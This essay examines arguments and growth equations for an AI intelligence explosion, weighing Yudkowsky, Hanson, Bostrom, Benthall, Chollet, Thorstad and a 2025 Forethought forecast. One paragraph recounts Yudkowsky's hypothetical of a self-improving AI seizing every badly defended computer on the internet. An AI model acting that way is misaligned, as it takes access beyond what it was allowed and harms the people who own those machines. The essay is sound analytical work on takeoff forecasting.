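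In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, one reader called the choice between fizzling and exploding a false dichotomy, because even exponential growth can have any rate, with no line between fast and slow. Yudkowsky had already restated his claim in another comment, saying that an AI system would be either too slow to matter much or too fast for people to react, because the range of speeds that people find manageable is a small part of all possible speeds. He compared this range to the narrow range of temperatures at which people can live, in a universe that is mostly much hotter or colder.

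This is a claim about k as much as about p, and it treats the speed of growth as if it were drawn at random. Another commenter objected that people will do all the work on AI at first, and that AI will depend on the human economy for some time afterwards. So growth starts at a manageable speed, and the question is how quickly it accelerates beyond that. If G doubles in a year at the crossover, then once G has grown a thousandfold, its doubling time is about nine hours with p = 2 and about six months with p = 1.1.

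*Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post, argues that even exponential growth in AI could be slow. It imagines that in 2080 an AI system matches the world's whole AI research community, which by then has 80 years of work behind it. If the system adds one more year's worth of progress each year, its software improves by 1/80 a year and takes about 55 years to double. (The post gives 58.)

But this slow result comes from the scale. The post measures software in years of research, which makes past progress linear by definition. If software had been doubling every two years until 2080, a system that worked at the same pace as the researchers would double it again in two years. So the 55-year doubling time is no better supported than Yudkowsky's keyhole.

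*Hard Takeoff* itself warns against quantitative forecasts. Yudkowsky expected discrete jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and thought that recursion would amplify even small irregularities. In one of his examples, an AI system needs fifty years to carry out its current plans to improve itself, then takes over every badly defended computer on the internet. Elsewhere in the post he supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power makes such a system only ten times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five.

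His point about small irregularities holds in the power law when p is above 1. With p = 2 and k = 1 per year, a system that starts at G = 1 reaches 10 after 0.9 years, while one that starts at 1.1 reaches 110, so a 10 percent head start becomes an elevenfold lead. With p = 0.5, the same head start shrinks to less than 2 percent after ten years. Forecasting is therefore hardest when p is above 1, which is also when the model produces an explosion.

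### Getting out what the modeller put in

A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* thinks that people shouldn't use schematic differential equations as if they meant something, and adds that even naive dimensional analysis shows they don't. The point about dimensional analysis goes too far, because k can have whatever units make the two sides match. It is a rate per year when p = 1 and a rate per year per unit of G when p = 2. But people can't compare values of k across laws with different exponents unless they first agree on a unit for G, which is why the table of positions lists doubling times instead.

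A more damaging problem is that these models' results restate their assumptions. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports, G takes 7.5 months to double, has risen a thousandfold by month 17.9 and becomes infinite at month 18. All three figures follow from an assumed growth rate before the crossover and an assumed recalcitrance that falls as 1/G, so they contain no information about machines beyond what Bostrom put in.

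Every valid deduction has this feature, but deductions can still surprise people. Moravec expected additive discoveries not to explode and found that they could. Few people would guess that Hanson's exponential reaches a thousandfold rise before Christiano's hyperbola does. The algebra can show whether a conclusion follows, but evidence for p has to come from elsewhere.

### Yudkowsky's case for microfoundations

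By 2013, Yudkowsky was arguing that researchers should examine what produces growth curves. In his paper, he recalls a 2001 conversation with Kurzweil, whose graph of Moore's law showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then a thousand brains and later a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked whether the trend should continue unchanged once there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going.

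Yudkowsky thought this got the order of causes wrong. Engineers design the faster chips, so engineers who think faster should produce them sooner. He imagined minds that think a million times as fast as people, so that a year of thought takes them 31 seconds. He suggested that nobody would still expect such minds to need eighteen months for the next generation of chips.

He supported this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, known as the Lucas critique. In earlier decades, economists had observed that lower unemployment came with higher inflation, a relation called the Phillips curve. When the US central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. The old relation had held only while people expected the old policy. Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a change requires modeling the underlying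 causes, such as preferences and technology, because a relation between aggregates may fail once its causes change.

The same objection applies to f(G). Even if someone measures p perfectly while people do the research, automation can alter it by changing who does the research, how they communicate and how much computing each of them needs. The economists' equation deals with part of the problem, because λ and β describe separate causes and automation changes the workforce L directly. But it still assumes that λ and β stay the same when the researchers are machines.

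Yudkowsky also listed observations that no single growth rule fits. Exponential increases in computing power raise a chess program's rating only linearly. World output has grown roughly exponentially. Human ancestors didn't need exponentially longer periods of evolution for each notable gain in ability. He argued that these are all true and reflect different parts of a function with many variables. He proposed modeling progress in chess as a function of both computing power and the time engineers spend on the algorithms. He said each side in the debate should then state its return curves and which past observations would refute them.

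This is a better research programme than arguing about one exponent, but it needs far more data. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited evidence, and his own account of how minds scale was informal and included no numbers. He thought that adding minds helps less than making them larger or faster, and that improving their design helps most. He criticised Hanson for modelling only additional minds. Hanson replied that he doesn't consider a factor negligible just because he leaves it out, and that modellers usually have to leave out important factors. That is also a fair defence of single-variable models, as long as nobody treats a factor's absence from the equation as evidence that it doesn't matter.

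### Hanson's test for new abstractions

Hanson distrusted the abstractions themselves. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories, so people should test an abstraction on familiar cases before they apply it to the distant future. By this standard, "optimisation power" and "recalcitrance" are poor concepts, because nobody had first used them to explain an ordinary industry.

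In his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson also looks at ordinary cases of the feedback loop. He notes that tools often help to improve other tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's main example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

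Yudkowsky called Engelbart's plan "insufficiently recursive", and *Why AI may not foom* supports this with a calculation. If programmers spend 5 percent of their time looking through code, a perfect tool for that task makes them only about 5 percent faster. Engelbart's tools improved parts of his team's work, but not the minds that did the rest. An AI system that could redesign its own thinking wouldn't have this particular limit, though a system that automates only some research tasks would.

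Hanson preferred to extrapolate from past changes in economic growth, such as the shifts to farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that people who reason this way choose different comparisons and get different answers. Kurzweil used Moore's law, for example, and one online commenter used prophecies of a new world, all of which had failed. Yudkowsky also argued that past cases are a good guide only when the new case resembles them, as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's.

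Both men have a point. The newer models partly meet Hanson's test because economists used λ and β to study ordinary industries before anyone applied them to automated AI research. λ and β therefore meet it better than recalcitrance does.

### Quantities without units

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way and gives no units for optimisation power or recalcitrance. No observation could contradict a formula that divides one unmeasured quantity by another. Benthall still calls the model useful for spelling out intuitions about self-modifying systems.

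Yudkowsky had already answered a similar objection. He imagined early scientists asking why fire is hot. They could point at the bright stuff coming out of a heap of sticks without defining it, and a definition such as "the release of phlogiston" would have built a false theory into the question. He thought people can likewise ask about an intelligence explosion by pointing at whatever lets brains play chess, invent guns and work out gravity.

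Pointing is enough for asking the question, but choosing p in the equation requires a scale, which pointing doesn't provide. Without a thermometer, a scientist can ask why fire is hot but can't say that something heats up in proportion to the square of its temperature.

Benthall replaces intelligence with prediction, which he thinks is a necessary part of it. A system that predicts by updating probabilities can become more accurate, compute faster, start from better prior beliefs or collect better data. He argues that accuracy can't go beyond a perfect calculation, speed can't exceed what the hardware allows, and a system can't intelligently choose priors that it hasn't learned from data. He concludes that changing the algorithm can't sustain an explosion, which would require better hardware and data from outside.

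Splitting intelligence into parts like this is a start on microfoundations. But a ceiling hardly slows growth until G gets near it, so these limits would rule out an explosion only if today's systems were already close to them.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. His main example was science, which produces tools and knowledge for more science. He thought its progress had been roughly linear despite exponentially growing resources, because bottlenecks and friction grow along with the effort.

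Yudkowsky had accepted much the same observation in 2013. He suspected that in many fields, exponentially greater investment yields only a constant amount of progress each year. But he blamed social factors, which reduce the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. He also mentioned the more familiar explanation that later science is harder. In the economists' equation, the first explanation is a low λ and the second is a high β. Both lower the returns parameter r while people do the research. Automation might fix the first problem if machines coordinate better than people, but it wouldn't make the remaining discoveries easier. Chollet's observation therefore doesn't show what automated research would do unless someone separates the two effects.

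Thorstad concentrates on difficulty, and compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but in the 2000s it led to less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and capital.

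Falling research productivity in drugs and crops shows that ideas get harder to find, but not what happens when the product itself does research, since drugs and crops don't. Chips are closer to the loop in question. By Thorstad's figure, the effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold over those 43 years, or about four doublings. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, which makes r about 5. Each doubling of capacity made the next one only about 14 percent harder. If the chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to their capacity, each doubling would have doubled the research force, and progress would have accelerated.

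Moore's law, Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns, shows that such returns can be compatible with an explosion. It isn't evidence for one, though, because doubling the number of transistors doesn't double the amount of research, new factories take years to build, and Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect the trend to end this decade if it hasn't already.

Yudkowsky made the opposite mistake. He claimed that if difficulty rose regularly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have improved computers more slowly than exponentially, which they did not. That would follow if the number of engineers had stayed constant. But if the workforce grows exponentially, the economists' equation gives exponential progress at any positive β, even one too large for an explosion. He notes in the same paper that Intel's investment in research and factories grew exponentially.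 He also mentions that computing power doubled faster than this investment did, and for chips he could have relied on that simpler fact.

Thorstad adds that claims of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth are extraordinary and so require extraordinary evidence. This argument is persuasive against anyone confident that G will grow by many orders of magnitude, but less so against someone who thinks p might be 1.2 over a tenfold rise in G and wants to know what would follow.

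### A forecast with guessed inputs

Forethought's 2025 forecast of the speed and size of a software explosion led to an argument about whether such models mislead people. One reader objected that the forecast was far more detailed than the knowledge behind it. For example, Forethought had estimated that the brain's learning algorithm could be fundamentally improved by a factor of 3 to 30. He asked why the factor couldn't be 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain it. He added that half the inputs to another estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. He worried that busy readers would see the equations and simulations and assume they were backed by evidence that didn't exist.

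Davidson, a co-author of the forecast, answered that the model was only four lines of code and that the paper was long because it covered each input from several angles. He agreed that the critic had found the weakest part, a catch-all for improvements not listed separately. Forethought had interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and combined their answers into a limit between four and ten orders of magnitude above the brain. Davidson conceded that the real uncertainty was larger than this range, removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper estimated, and added warnings about guesswork.

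Davidson disagreed that a vaguer paper would have been better. He argued that without the simulation, he would have understood less well what his own guesses implied, and nobody else could have replaced those guesses with their own. Another commenter thought an informal guess would be more honest when the least certain input determines almost the whole result. The original critic agreed with Davidson that crude estimates can be worth sharing when nothing better exists, as long as their authors stress how crude they are.

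Suppose p is 1.1, the first doubling takes three months, and growth continues until it stops abruptly at a ceiling. Growth stops after 27 months if the ceiling is four orders of magnitude above the starting level, and after 40 months if it is ten orders above. So the guess about the limit changes the final level of G by a factor of a million, but the date at which growth ends by only about a year. The critic was right that we can't tell from the forecast how large an explosion would be. But with Davidson's four lines of code, unlike with an informal guess, anyone who prefers three million to 30 can enter that number and see which results change.
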